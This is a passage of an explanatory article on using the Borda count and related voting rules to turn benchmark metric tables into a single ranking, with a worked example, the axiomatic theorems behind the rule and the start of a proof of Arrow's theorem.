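# The Borda count for combining several performance metrics into one ranking

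## How the Borda count turns a table of metrics into one ranking

The Borda count is a rule for combining several rankings of the same candidates into one. A candidate earns points for its place on each ranking, in equal steps from last place to first, and the totals give the final order. The rule comes from the theory of elections and is named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799). When language models, forecasting methods or athletes have been measured on several metrics, the Borda count can put them in a single order by counting each metric's ranking as one ballot.

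The example table compares four invented systems on five metrics. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and accuracy under perturbation is the same share after slight changes to the inputs. Calibration error is the gap between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The last two metrics are running time and cost.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy under perturbation | Calibration error | Seconds | Dollars |
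|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

### From metric values to ballots

Adding up each row of the table doesn't give a useful ranking, because the order depends on the units. With time in seconds, cost in dollars, and error, time and cost counted as negative numbers, B comes first with −1.16, followed by C (−2.24), A (−6.32) and D (−9.87). This is the same as the order by cost, because the dollar amounts are the largest numbers in the table. If we instead record time in minutes and cost in thousands of dollars, A leads with 1.64 to B's 1.62.

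*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with three systems and six tasks. Values run from 10 to 15 on one task and never exceed 5 on the others. Averaging the values ranks the system that does best on the large-valued task first, while adding up ranks reverses the whole order. The usual remedy is to rescale every metric to a common range. Colombo and colleagues object that some metrics have no upper or lower limit to rescale by, and that a common range doesn't account for how hard each task is. Metrics without limits can still be rescaled by the best and worst values among the systems being compared, but then one very slow system stretches the time scale for all the others.

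The Borda count needs only the order of the results in each column, so the metrics can have different units, but it must be clear whether higher or lower values are better. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, flip the sign of any metric where lower is better, so that larger numbers are always better. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for vision models that learn a task from example images, achieves the same result by giving better ranks to lower values on its error metrics. The direction is usually obvious, but sometimes it requires judgement. For example, Gordienko and colleagues count shorter outputs as better, which suits a user who pays for length but might not suit one who wants an explanation.

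Once it is settled whether higher or lower values are better for each metric, all the systems can be ranked on that metric. Each of these rankings is called a ballot. In the table, the first three metrics each give the order A, B, C, D, while seconds and dollars both give B, C, A, D.

### Points, average ranks and win rates

With n systems, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives n − 1 points for first place on a ballot, n − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. For a system x the total is

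Borda(x) = sum over all ballots of (n − rank of x on that ballot).

Here n is 4, so the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| System | Accuracy | Perturbed | Calibration | Seconds | Dollars | Borda total | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
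| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

B wins by one point. It ranks first on only two metrics, compared with A's three, but it never ranks below second, whereas A ranks third on time and cost.

Any points that fall by equal steps from first place to last would give the same ranking as 3, 2, 1, 0. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda wrote the values of the places from last upward as a, a + b, a + 2b and so on, and remarked that a and b can be whatever one likes. He gave last place 1 point. That would raise each total here by five, to 16, 17, 12 and 5, and the order would stay the same.

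Unequal steps between places can change the ranking. A positional rule gives fixed points for each place on a ballot and ranks systems by their totals. The Borda count is the positional rule with equal steps. Plurality voting is another positional rule, which gives 1 point for first place and nothing for the rest. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to machine-learning leaderboards, has a toy example with four systems and five tasks, in which one system comes first on two tasks and last on the other three. Plurality ranks it first, since no rival has more than one first place. Borda ranks it last, with 6 points to its rivals' 9, 8 and 7.

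The last two columns of the table above carry the same information as the Borda total. Average rank is the mean of a system's places. With m ballots and n systems, the Borda total equals m × (n − average rank), which for A is 5 × (4 − 1.8) = 11. Mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a system beats on each ballot. A system earns one point for each rival it beats, so second place among four earns two of a possible three points. Mean win rate is therefore the Borda total divided by its maximum, m × (n − 1). For A, it is 11/15. In their paper on *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) write out the proof that average rank and average win rate always order systems the same way.

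They also prove that Bradley–Terry scores give the same order as win rates if every system has run on the same tasks. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings, assigns each system a strength, chosen so that differences in strength best predict which system beats which. The proof doesn't cover ratings built from matches in which systems have faced different opponents.

Benchmark papers use the Borda count under several names. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* reports average ranks. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares text-retrieval models, scores each model on each task as 100 × (N − rank)/(N − 1), where N is the number of models, and averages the scores over tasks. Without ties, this average is the model's mean win rate as a percentage.

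Win rate is probably the easiest of these to interpret. B's 0.80 is the chance that B beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen metric. D's zero means that the other three did better on every metric, but D could still be an excellent system if the others were even better. The total ignores the size of the differences, as Shchur and colleagues note of win rates. It also depends on which systems are compared, so removing D lowers A's win rate from 0.73 to 0.60 without any change in A.

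### Ties and missing results

Suppose the test set is too small to distinguish an accuracy of 0.90 from one of 0.88, so A and B tie on that ballot. Shchur and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. A and B would then each get 2.5 points, the average of the points for first and second place, and B's overall lead would grow from 1 point to 2, with 12.5 points for B and 10.5 for A.

*HAKARI-Bench* instead uses competition ranks, in which tied systems share the better rank and the next rank goes unused. In the example, A and B would both receive 3 points for accuracy. B would again lead by 2 points, but the metric would award 7 points in total instead of 6, so a metric with many ties raises the totals of the systems that tie. Gordienko and colleagues break ties alphabetically, then repeat the analysis with the alphabet reversed and with ten random orders. Alphabetical order would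 leave B ahead by 1 point, and the reverse by 3. B wins under every rule here, but in a closer contest the tie rule could change the winner. Rerunning the count under a second rule is an easy way to check.

Missing results also need a rule, because a system that is not ranked on a ballot gets no points from it. When a model crashes or runs out of time, Shchur and colleagues give it the error of a simple baseline forecast that repeats the last season's values. The model then ties with the baseline on that task, usually near the bottom.

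### Metrics, datasets or both as voters

The example has one table, but a real benchmark often has one for every dataset, so whoever combines them must decide what counts as a voter. *Vote'n'Rank* treats each task as a voter. Gordienko and colleagues treat each metric as a voter within a dataset, then combine the resulting rankings across datasets. Colombo and colleagues treat each test item as a voter, with the systems ranked by their scores on that item.

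The simplest option, pooling every ballot into one count, gives a task with six metrics six times the weight of a task with one. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* instead gives every task equal weight, however many metrics it has. It averages each metric over the datasets of a task, ranks the models on each metric, averages those ranks within the task, and then averages the results over tasks.

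Averaging ranks, as that benchmark does, preserves how far apart two systems were within a task. The two-level procedure of Colombo and colleagues instead runs a full Borda count on the items of each task and passes only the resulting order to the second round, where a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one.

The grouping matters even in the small table. If the three quality metrics form one group and the two efficiency metrics another, and each group gets a single ballot, the totals become A 4, B 5, C 3 and D 0. B still wins, but A no longer ranks above B on most ballots, because each now ranks above the other on one.

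Shchur and colleagues warn against combining conflicting metrics within a task, because it becomes unclear what a forecast is supposed to achieve. They score every task on more than one metric, but publish separate rankings for point forecasts and for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, is tenth of 21 models in the first ranking and fifteenth in the second. A combined Borda count would have placed it in between, and a user who needs only one kind of forecast would have learned less.

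### Pairwise majority, the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking

The Borda count and some of its main rivals can be computed from the same grid of head-to-head results. Each cell gives the number of metrics on which the row system beats the column system.

| | A | B | C | D | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 5 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

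Borda proved that the row sums always equal the Borda totals. With three candidates, a first place gives a candidate two head-to-head votes, a second place one and a last place none, the same as the points for those places.

Pairwise majority treats each cell separately, placing A above B when more ballots rank A above B than the reverse. A beats B three to two and also beats C and D, so A is the Condorcet winner, the system that beats every other by pairwise majority. The Borda count picks B instead because, unlike pairwise majority, it takes the size of each win into account. B loses to A by one ballot but beats C on all five, while A beats C on only three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a 21-voter example with the same pattern, in which the Borda winner loses to the Condorcet winner by 10 votes to 11 but beats the weakest candidate 21 to 0. Philosophers and voting theorists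 have defended both winners, and the encyclopedia calls the debate unsettled.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that mean win rate and pairwise majority aggregate results in a different order. Mean win rate first combines a model's comparisons within each task and then averages over tasks. Pairwise majority first counts, for each pair of models, how many tasks each one wins, so adding or removing a third model cannot change the result for that pair.

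The drawback is that the verdicts may not form a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues show this with three language models on the formal logic questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models rank GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on time; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on output length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. There is no Condorcet winner, and no order agrees with all three results. A Borda count on those ballots gives each model 3 points, which is consistent but doesn't separate the models.

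The Kemeny ranking is the order that differs from the ballots on the fewest pairs, counted over all ballots. In the example it is A, B, C, D. The three quality metrics match that order on every pair, while seconds and dollars each differ from it on two pairs (A against B, and A against C), for a total of 4 differences. The Borda order B, A, C, D has 5. Colombo and colleagues regard the Kemeny ranking as the ideal and the Borda count as a practical substitute. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of systems grows. They cite a proof that the Borda order never has more than five times the minimum number of differences.

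### History, and where the voting analogy is loose

The idea is more than three centuries older than Borda. In 1433 Nicholas of Cusa proposed it as a way for the seven prince-electors of the Holy Roman Empire to choose a king. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim describe his scheme in a chapter of Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto's *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008). Each elector would receive one slip per candidate and mark the least suitable with 1, the next with 2, and so on. A teller would add up each candidate's numbers, and the candidate with the highest total would win.

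As a precaution, Cusa barred an elector who was himself a candidate from scoring his own name. Hägele and Pukelsheim point out that this rule can make the top choice lose. With ten candidates, an elector whom all seven electors consider the best gets 6 × 10 = 60 points, while the agreed second-best, scored by all seven, gets 7 × 9 = 63 and becomes king. A system with one missing result on a leaderboard can lose in the same way.

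Borda presented his version to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published it in 1784. He was criticizing the ordinary vote, in which each elector names one candidate. In his example, 21 electors choose among three candidates. One candidate wins the ordinary vote with 8 votes, although the other 13 electors all rank that candidate last. Counting by places puts the same candidate last. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, used the pairwise comparisons differently and held that a candidate who beats every other one-on-one should win. Barnett (2020) recounts in *The French Connection* that both men's works on voting were then essentially forgotten until the twentieth century.

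Borda gave two reasons for his points, and neither carries over easily to metrics. The first concerns the equal steps between ranks. If an elector ranks three candidates, the middle one could lie anywhere between the other two in merit, and nobody has grounds for placing him nearer to one than to the other. This argument depends on not knowing the distances between candidates, but with metrics we usually do know them. For example, B's accuracy of 0.88 is close to A's 0.90 and far from C's 0.75. Using only the order discards this information, which may be sensible when the metrics have incompatible units but needs a different justification from Borda's.

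The second reason concerns the voters. Borda wrote that each elector's ballot counts the same "because of the supposed equality among all the electors". People have a claim to an equal vote because they have interests in the outcome. Metrics have no interests, so they have no such claim. One could instead treat ballots as imperfect judgements of a single underlying quality. This view fits the first three columns of the table fairly well. Gordienko and colleagues find that rankings by different accuracy metrics mostly agree, and take this as a sign that those metrics measure the same thing. This view fits the other two columns badly, since a price is not an estimate of accuracy.

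So whoever builds the ranking chooses which metrics to include and whether to give each an equal vote. If one more accuracy measure is added that orders the systems A, B, C, D, then A and B tie at 14 points each. If a second measure with the same order is added, A wins by 17 to 16.

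## Proofs in Borda's favour: unanimity, worst performers and best performers

The Borda count puts B ahead of A in the example table by one point, but a single table can't show whether it is a good rule. Voting theorists start from axioms, which are properties a rule ought to have on every possible set of ballots, and prove which rules satisfy them. Many rules satisfy the least controversial axioms. Adding one or two more specific ones leaves only the Borda count.

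### Equal treatment, monotonicity and unanimity

The Borda count with half points for ties is anonymous and neutral. Anonymity requires that all metrics count equally, so swapping the accuracy and cost ballots leaves the result unchanged. Counting accuracy twice would violate anonymity. Neutrality requires that all systems be treated equally, so if two systems swap all their results, they also swap places in the ranking. A method that settles ties alphabetically is therefore not neutral. Without these properties, whoever builds the ranking could favour a metric or a system without anyone noticing.

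Neutrality is hard to object to, but anonymity is restrictive outside elections. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019) point out in *How Should We Score Athletes and Candidates* that championship organisers may have good reason to give a difficult race more weight.

A ranking rule is monotonic if a system never drops in the ranking because it did better on some metric while the order of the others stayed the same. Without this property, a developer could lower a product's rank by improving it. In 1973 Smith proved that a positional rule is monotonic exactly when its points run from most for first place to least for last. He also found that rules that eliminate candidates in rounds are not monotonic.

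Suppose we rank three systems on each of 17 tasks, and the rule for combining the rankings removes the system with the fewest first places, then recounts. Six tasks give the order X, Y, Z, five give Z, X, Y, four give Y, Z, X and two give Y, X, Z. Z has only five first places and is removed, and X then beats Y by 11 tasks to 6. If X instead overtakes Y on the last two tasks, Y has only four first places and is removed instead of Z. Z then beats X by 9 to 8, so X loses the top spot because it did better on two tasks.

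Unanimity requires a system that beats another on every metric to rank above it overall. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2016), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, call this "the least disputable principle in social choice". The Borda count satisfies it because the better system earns more points on every metric. Plurality does not satisfy it. C beats D on all five metrics, but the two tie at zero because neither comes first on any metric.

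In the example table, unanimity settles four of the six pairs. B must rank above C, and A, B and C must all rank above D. This leaves three possible orders, with A first, second or third. Unanimity doesn't narrow them further, because A beats B and C on some metrics and loses to them on others.

### Consistency, and why it leads to points

Consistency requires that when two separate sets of ballots both put X above Y, the pooled ballots do so too. For example, if X ranks above Y on both the English and the Chinese leaderboards of a benchmark, it would be odd for Y to rank above X on the combined leaderboard. Skowron and colleagues argue that rejecting this requirement would be hard to justify, since it would mean treating large and small electorates differently.

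Every positional rule is consistent, because the points from separate sets of tasks can be added together. If X leads Y by 4 points on the English tasks and by 2 on the Chinese ones, X leads by 6 on the two sets combined.

Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can't manage this. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give a short proof with nine ballots, which works as follows for tasks:

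- Six tasks form a cycle: two rank the systems X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X and two rank them Z, X, Y. There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule has to name one or more winners in some other way. Say X is among them. (If not, relabel the systems.)
- Three more tasks rank the systems X, Z, Y twice and Z, X, Y once. X beats each rival on most of these tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner and the rule must choose it.
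- On all nine tasks together, Z beats X by five to four and Y by five to four. The rule must now choose Z, although X won on both sets.

The Borda count gives a three-way tie on the first six tasks and puts X ahead of Z by 5 points to 4 on the other three. On all nine tasks, X leads Z by 11 points to 10.

Brandt and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that searches for contradictions among logical conditions, and found that eight ballots are enough for such a conflict, or five if the rule also treats all ballots and all candidates equally. The two ideals are therefore incompatible even for small sets of metrics.

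Other pairwise rules have the same problem. Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with seven candidates in which two groups of ballots produce the same complete ranking under Copeland's rule, but pooling them reverses the order of two candidates.

Repeatedly removing the system with the lowest Borda total and recounting always puts a Condorcet winner first, but Goto and Nakada (2026) prove in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that this method isn't consistent. In their example, six ballots give the order X, Y, Z. Adding twelve ballots on which all three have equal Borda totals changes the order to Y, X, Z. Y beats X by eight to four on those twelve ballots, but that margin affects the order only after Z is removed.

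Smith and the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in the 1970s that if a rule for turning ballots into a ranking treats all voters and all candidates equally, and is consistent and continuous, it must be a positional rule, which ranks candidates by the points they get for their places on the ballots. Continuity means that if one set of ballots puts Y strictly above X, enough copies of that set will outweigh any fixed set that puts X above Y. Without continuity, the only other possible rules are those that use further lists of points to break ties left by the first.

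The theorem doesn't determine how many points each place earns. Skowron and colleagues note that, without unanimity, Young's version even allows a lower place to earn more than a higher one. With unanimity, the points must fall from each place to the next, but both 3, 2, 1, 0 and 10, 5, 2, 0 meet that condition. Choosing between such lists requires looking at what happens when the set of competitors changes.

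### Systems that come last on everything

A system that comes last on every ballot is a unanimous loser. Kondratev and colleagues propose that such a system must come last overall and that removing it must leave the order of the others unchanged. They call these two requirements independence of unanimous losers.

The second requirement makes sense because every rival beats such a system every time, so its results can't help tell the rivals apart. The requirement also prevents anyone from changing the winner by entering a hopeless competitor in a race or adding an outdated baseline to a leaderboard.

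The Borda count meets both requirements. In the example, D comes last with 0 points. Without D, the places are worth 2, 1 and 0, so A, B and C each lose one point on each of the five metrics. Their totals fall from 11, 12 and 7 to 6, 7 and 2, and the gaps between them stay the same. The same argument works for any number of metrics.

Plurality fails the first requirement because D ties with C. Antiplurality, which gives one point for every place except last, fails the second because removing D breaks a three-way tie between A, B and C. All three have 5 points when D is included, but without D, B has 5, A has 3 and C has 2.

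Score averaging can fail more severely, such as when it rescales every metric to run from 0 for the worst system to 1 for the best. Suppose D took 300 seconds and cost 800 dollars, instead of 3 seconds and 8 dollars. D would still be last on every metric, but it would stretch both scales enough for A to beat B by 4.99 points to 4.75. Without D, B would win by 4.65 to 3.00. Under the Borda count, D's time and cost make no difference as long as D stays last.

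On its own, the condition does little to narrow the choice of points, because any decreasing list satisfies it if the list loses its last number whenever there is one fewer candidate. But some well-known procedures that use more than a single list of points fail it. Kondratev and colleagues mention Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes every candidate whose Borda total is average or below.

### Systems that come first on everything

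The matching condition for best performers is that a system ranked first on every ballot, a unanimous winner, must come first overall. Removing it must also leave the others in the same order. This matters whenever a new model beats every existing one on every metric, because its results give no information about how the older models compare with each other.

Plurality violates the condition. If such a model were added to the example table, it would get all five first places, and A, B, C and D would tie at zero.

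Many points systems in sport break it too. Kondratev and colleagues give the example of the women's individual event in the 2013/14 Biathlon World Cup, which consisted of two races. Gabriela Soukalová won both. The first thirteen places were worth 60, 54, 48, 43, 40, 38, 36, 34, 32, 31, 30, 29 and 28 points. Nadezhda Skardino finished fourth overall and Franziska Hildebrand fifth. If the organisers had disqualified Soukalová, everyone behind her would have moved up one place in each race, and Hildebrand would have finished ahead of Skardino.

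| Athlete | Places | Points | Places without Soukalová | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skardino | 7th, 7th | 36 + 36 = 72 | 6th, 6th | 38 + 38 = 76 |
| Hildebrand | 13th, 4th | 28 + 43 = 71 | 12th, 3rd | 29 + 48 = 77 |

The cause is the uneven point steps between places. Skardino gains 2 points in each race, while Hildebrand gains 1 point for moving from 13th to 12th and 5 for moving from 4th to 3rd. With Borda points every step is worth the same, and Skardino would lead Hildebrand by 3 points with or without Soukalová.

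Equal steps always satisfy the condition. If points start from 0 for last place, adding a unanimous winner doesn't change anyone else's points.

### Why the two conditions together force geometric points

The biathlon list passes the test for losers and fails the one for winners. Kondratev and colleagues prove that only one family of positional rules passes both. The derivation takes a few steps:

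1. Adding the same number to every place, or multiplying all the points by the same positive number, never changes the order. So we can set last place to 0 and second-to-last to 1. The place above that must be worth more than 1, say 1 + p with p above zero.
2. Now take four systems and call the value of first place x. From the bottom up, the points are 0, 1, 1 + p and x.
3. If a unanimous winner leaves, the other three systems were competing for 0, 1 and 1 + p. If a unanimous loser leaves, they were competing for 1, 1 + p and x.
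4. Either way three systems remain, and the rule has only one list of points for three systems. Both lists must always give the same order as that one. This is possible only if the two lists are the same apart from adding a constant and rescaling. If they weren't, one could construct ballots on which they disagree, as the two biathletes' results do.
5. Adding a constant and rescaling don't affect the ratio between steps. In the first list the upper step is p times the lower one. In the second list the lower step is p, so the upper one must be p². Therefore x = 1 + p + p².

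The same argument for five systems gives 1 + p + p² + p³ for first place, and the pattern continues for more systems. Each step up is worth p times the step below it, so the rules are called geometric. When p = 1, all steps are equal and the rule is the Borda count. Differences near the top matter most when p is above 1, and differences near the bottom matter most when p is below 1.

In the example, A has three first places and two third places, so its total is 3(1 + p + p²) + 2. B has three second places and two first places, so its total is 3(1 + p) + 2(1 + p + p²). A's total minus B's is p² − 2p, or p(p − 2), so B leads when p is below 2 and A leads when p is above 2.

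| p | Points from last place to first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 7.25 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 (Borda) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4, 13 | 41 | 38 | 11 | 0 |

Kondratev and colleagues report that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed points that double with each place (1, 2, 4, 8), which give the same order as p = 2. He reasoned that if a voter's support for one candidate is x, support for the next could be anything smaller, so x/2 is a fair middle value. In this example, B wins under Borda's assumption about the unknown distances, while Laplace's assumption produces a tie.

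At extreme values of p, the family turns into rules that don't need points. When p is very large, the system with the most first places wins, second places break ties, and so on, as in an Olympic medal table. When p is close to zero, the system with the fewest last places wins, and the number of second-to-last places breaks ties.

The two conditions thus leave only p to be chosen, but they give no reason to prefer p = 1 to any other value. Someone who wants A to win can choose p = 3, and adding performers that rank first or last on every metric still won't change the order of the others.

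### Reversal symmetry and other routes to equal steps

Kondratev and colleagues retell a story by Donald Saari and Steven Barney about a university department that voted on three candidates. The voters ranked them from best to worst, but the chair thought the ballots ran from worst to best. When the department discovered the mistake and recounted, the same candidate won, so he had come out as both the worst and the best choice.

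Reversal symmetry requires that a system that is the sole winner not be the sole winner again when every ballot is reversed. Someone could reverse the rankings in a table of metrics in the same way by reading accuracies as error rates and rewards as penalties.

Plurality fails on the example that Borda gave the French Academy, because the same candidate wins when every ballot is reversed. That candidate was first for 8 electors and last for the other 13, so reversing the ballots gives the candidate 13 first places. With Borda points, reversing a ballot turns 3 points into 0 and 2 into 1, so each total T in the example table becomes 15 − T. The new totals are D 15, C 8, A 4 and B 3, the reverse of the original order.

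Within the geometric family, p must be 1. If each step is p times the one below it, then on reversed ballots each step is 1/p times the one below, and p equals 1/p only when p is 1.

The full theorem is stronger because it requires only one of the two independence conditions, for losers or for winners. The Borda count is the only positional rule that satisfies either condition together with reversal symmetry. For three systems, the proof from the loser condition is short. The points must fall from each place to the next, so we can write them as 2, 1 and s, with s below 1.

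- Suppose s is above 0. Take the ballots X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; Y, Z, X; and Z, Y, X. X gets 4 + 2s points and each of the others gets 4 + s, so X wins. Reversing all four ballots produces the same four ballots, so X wins again.
- Suppose s is below 0. Take the ballots Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. X gets 2 points and the others get 2 + s, so X wins. Reversing these two ballots also changes nothing.

The only remaining possibility is s = 0, so the steps are equal. When a fourth system is added, the loser condition implies that the steps between the top three places are still equal, and similar ballots determine the value of last place. The proof continues in the same way for any number of systems.

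Young had found another proof in the Borda count's favour in 1974, which doesn't involve removing anyone. Goto and Nakada list his four axioms as neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires the result to match the ballot when there is only one. Cancellation requires a complete tie whenever every pair of candidates ties head-to-head. Young proved that the Borda count is the only method of selecting winners that meets all four, and Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein extended the result to full rankings in 1981.

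Cancellation makes the steps in points between places equal. On the two ballots X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X, every pair is tied at one each, so cancellation requires all three to tie overall. X gets the points for first and last place, while Y gets those for second place twice, so they tie only if second place is worth the average of first and last. Plurality violates cancellation because it gives X and Z one point each and Y none.

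Cancellation is less clearly desirable than unanimity. X and Z are each best on one metric and worst on the other, while Y is in the middle on both. Someone who wants a dependable all-rounder might reasonably prefer Y.

The economist Eric Maskin gives a more recent proof in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (2025). He considers independence of irrelevant alternatives too strict because it prevents a rule from taking the strength of preferences into account. In his weaker version, the order of two candidates may also depend on how many others stand between them on each ballot. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with several standard axioms.

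Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of voters, whereas a benchmark might have only five metrics. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the proof to finite numbers of voters, but needed an extra axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the result too much. This axiom is natural for large electorates. It is less obvious when each metric is one of only five ballots, because changing one ballot changes a fifth of the evidence.

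### Majority winners and majority losers

A majority winner comes first on more than half of the ballots. In the example this is A, which is best on three of the five metrics, but the Borda count ranks it second. Many people would see that as a defect. Kondratev and colleagues prove that, among rules that use points (with further lists of points to break ties if necessary) and satisfy the winner condition, only the medal-table rule guarantees first place to every majority winner.

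That rule ignores everything below first place unless there is a tie. A system that was best on three metrics and worst on two would beat one that was best on two and second on three. A majority of metrics may also mean little. A has one only because the table counts three similar quality measures separately.

The Borda count can even rank a system first overall when it is first on no metric. Suppose three metrics rank four systems, and one system is second on all three. Each of the others is first once, third once and last once. The system that is always second gets 6 points, and the others get 4 each. Kondratev and colleagues show that every geometric rule with a finite p allows such an outcome for some set of ballots. In 1999, under a different points system, Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc motorcycle world championship without winning a race.

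A majority loser is a system that comes last on more than half of the ballots. The Borda count never ranks such a system first. With n systems, a majority loser gets 0 points on more than half of the ballots and at most n − 1 on each of the rest, so its total is less than half of the maximum. The average total across all systems is exactly half of the maximum, so at least one other system must have a higher total.

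Of all positional rules that satisfy both independence conditions, only the geometric ones with p no greater than 1 guarantee that a majority loser never wins. The Borda count is the case p = 1, so of these rules it gives the most weight to top places.

Laplace's points don't give the guarantee. Suppose systems X, Y and Z finish in the order XYZ on four tasks, XZY on two, YZX on three and ZYX on four. X is last on 7 of the 13 tasks. With 3 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, X wins with 18 points to 17 each for Y and Z. With Borda points, X comes last with 12 points, behind Y with 14 and Z with 13.

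The guarantee covers only first place. If two ballots read X, Y, Z and three read Y, Z, X, then X is last on most ballots but still beats Z by 4 Borda points to 3. A points-based rule that satisfies the loser condition has to rank systems by their number of last places if a majority loser is always to come last. This is the opposite extreme from the medal table.

### Different properties lead to different rules

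These theorems all show that anyone who wants certain properties must use a certain rule, but they can't show that a given user should want those properties. Skowron and colleagues describe choosing a voting rule as committing to the axioms that define it, which is a practical way to use the proofs. Someone who adopts the Borda count accepts, for instance, that moving from last place to second-to-last counts as much as moving from second to first.

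The Borda count (p = 1) may not suit the purpose of the ranking. A hospital choosing software that must not fail badly on any metric has a reason to set p below 1, while a research group that wants the most exceptional system and can accept its weaknesses has a reason to set p above 1. Kondratev and colleagues similarly note that sports organisers rarely use the Borda count or either extreme of the family, because they have goals that no axiom captures. They suggest values below 1 for recommending films to groups, to balance average enjoyment against the misery of the least happy member.

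A different set of reasonable axioms can also lead to a rule that doesn't use points. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) cites Young's 1988 theorem about the Kemeny ranking. The theorem uses a version of consistency for complete rankings, which requires that if two sets of ballots produce the same full ranking, the pooled ballots produce it too. Among rules that satisfy this condition as well as anonymity, neutrality and unanimity, only Kemeny's keeps the remaining order unchanged whenever the system ranked first or last overall is removed.

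This protection is broader than the Borda count's, since the system that drops out needn't be first or last on every metric. But Kemeny's rule doesn't satisfy the stronger form of consistency. Kondratev and colleagues point out that under this rule, a biathlete could rank first in every category of a championship and still not rank first overall.

The conditions for unanimous losers and winners apply only to systems that are worst or best on every metric, so the value of the broader protection depends on how often such systems occur. In the example, the conditions protect the ranking when D is removed. C is then last overall, but the conditions don't cover its removal because it beats A on time and cost. If C is removed too, A beats B by 3 points to 2.

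## Proofs of what positional rules cannot do

In the example table, B leads A by 12 Borda points to 11. If C's developer withdraws C, the places among the three remaining systems are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and A leads.

| System | Borda total with C | Borda total without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | – |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Although the measurements of A and B stay the same, their order changes because C stood between them on time and cost. B led A by two places on each of those metrics, which was worth 4 points and outweighed A's 3-point lead on the quality metrics. Without C, B leads by only one place on each, which is worth 2 points.

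The same reversal can happen while C stays in the table. Suppose a new version of C takes 2.5 seconds and costs 7 dollars, and so falls behind A on both. A then has 13 points and B has 12. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two systems depend only on how the ballots rank those two.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the rule doesn't solve the problem, as long as the rule uses only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions. For metrics and systems they are:

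- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of ballots.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties. It never puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.
- Unanimity: if every metric puts X above Y, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single metric that the result follows whenever that metric puts one system above another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.

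With three or more systems, no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count meets the first four. Ranking by accuracy alone meets all except non-dictatorship.

To show why the conditions conflict, we call a group of metrics decisive if the combined ranking puts one system above another whenever every metric in the group does.

1. By unanimity, the group of all metrics is decisive.
2. Take any decisive group of two or more metrics and split it in two. Let the first part rank the systems X, Y, Z, the second part Z, X, Y, and all metrics outside the group Y, Z, X. The whole group puts X above Y, so the result must too.
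3. The result must also place Z somewhere. If Z goes below X, the first part has prevailed on that pair against every other metric. If Z goes level with X or higher, it is above Y, and the second part has prevailed on Z and Y against every other metric.
4. Say the first part prevailed on X and Z. By independence, it does so whenever the ballots split that way on X and Z. Now let the first part rank X, Z, W, and let all the others put Z above both X and W. The result has X above Z, and by unanimity Z above W, so X is above W, whatever the other metrics say about X and W. Similar steps cover every other pair, so the first part is decisive on its own.
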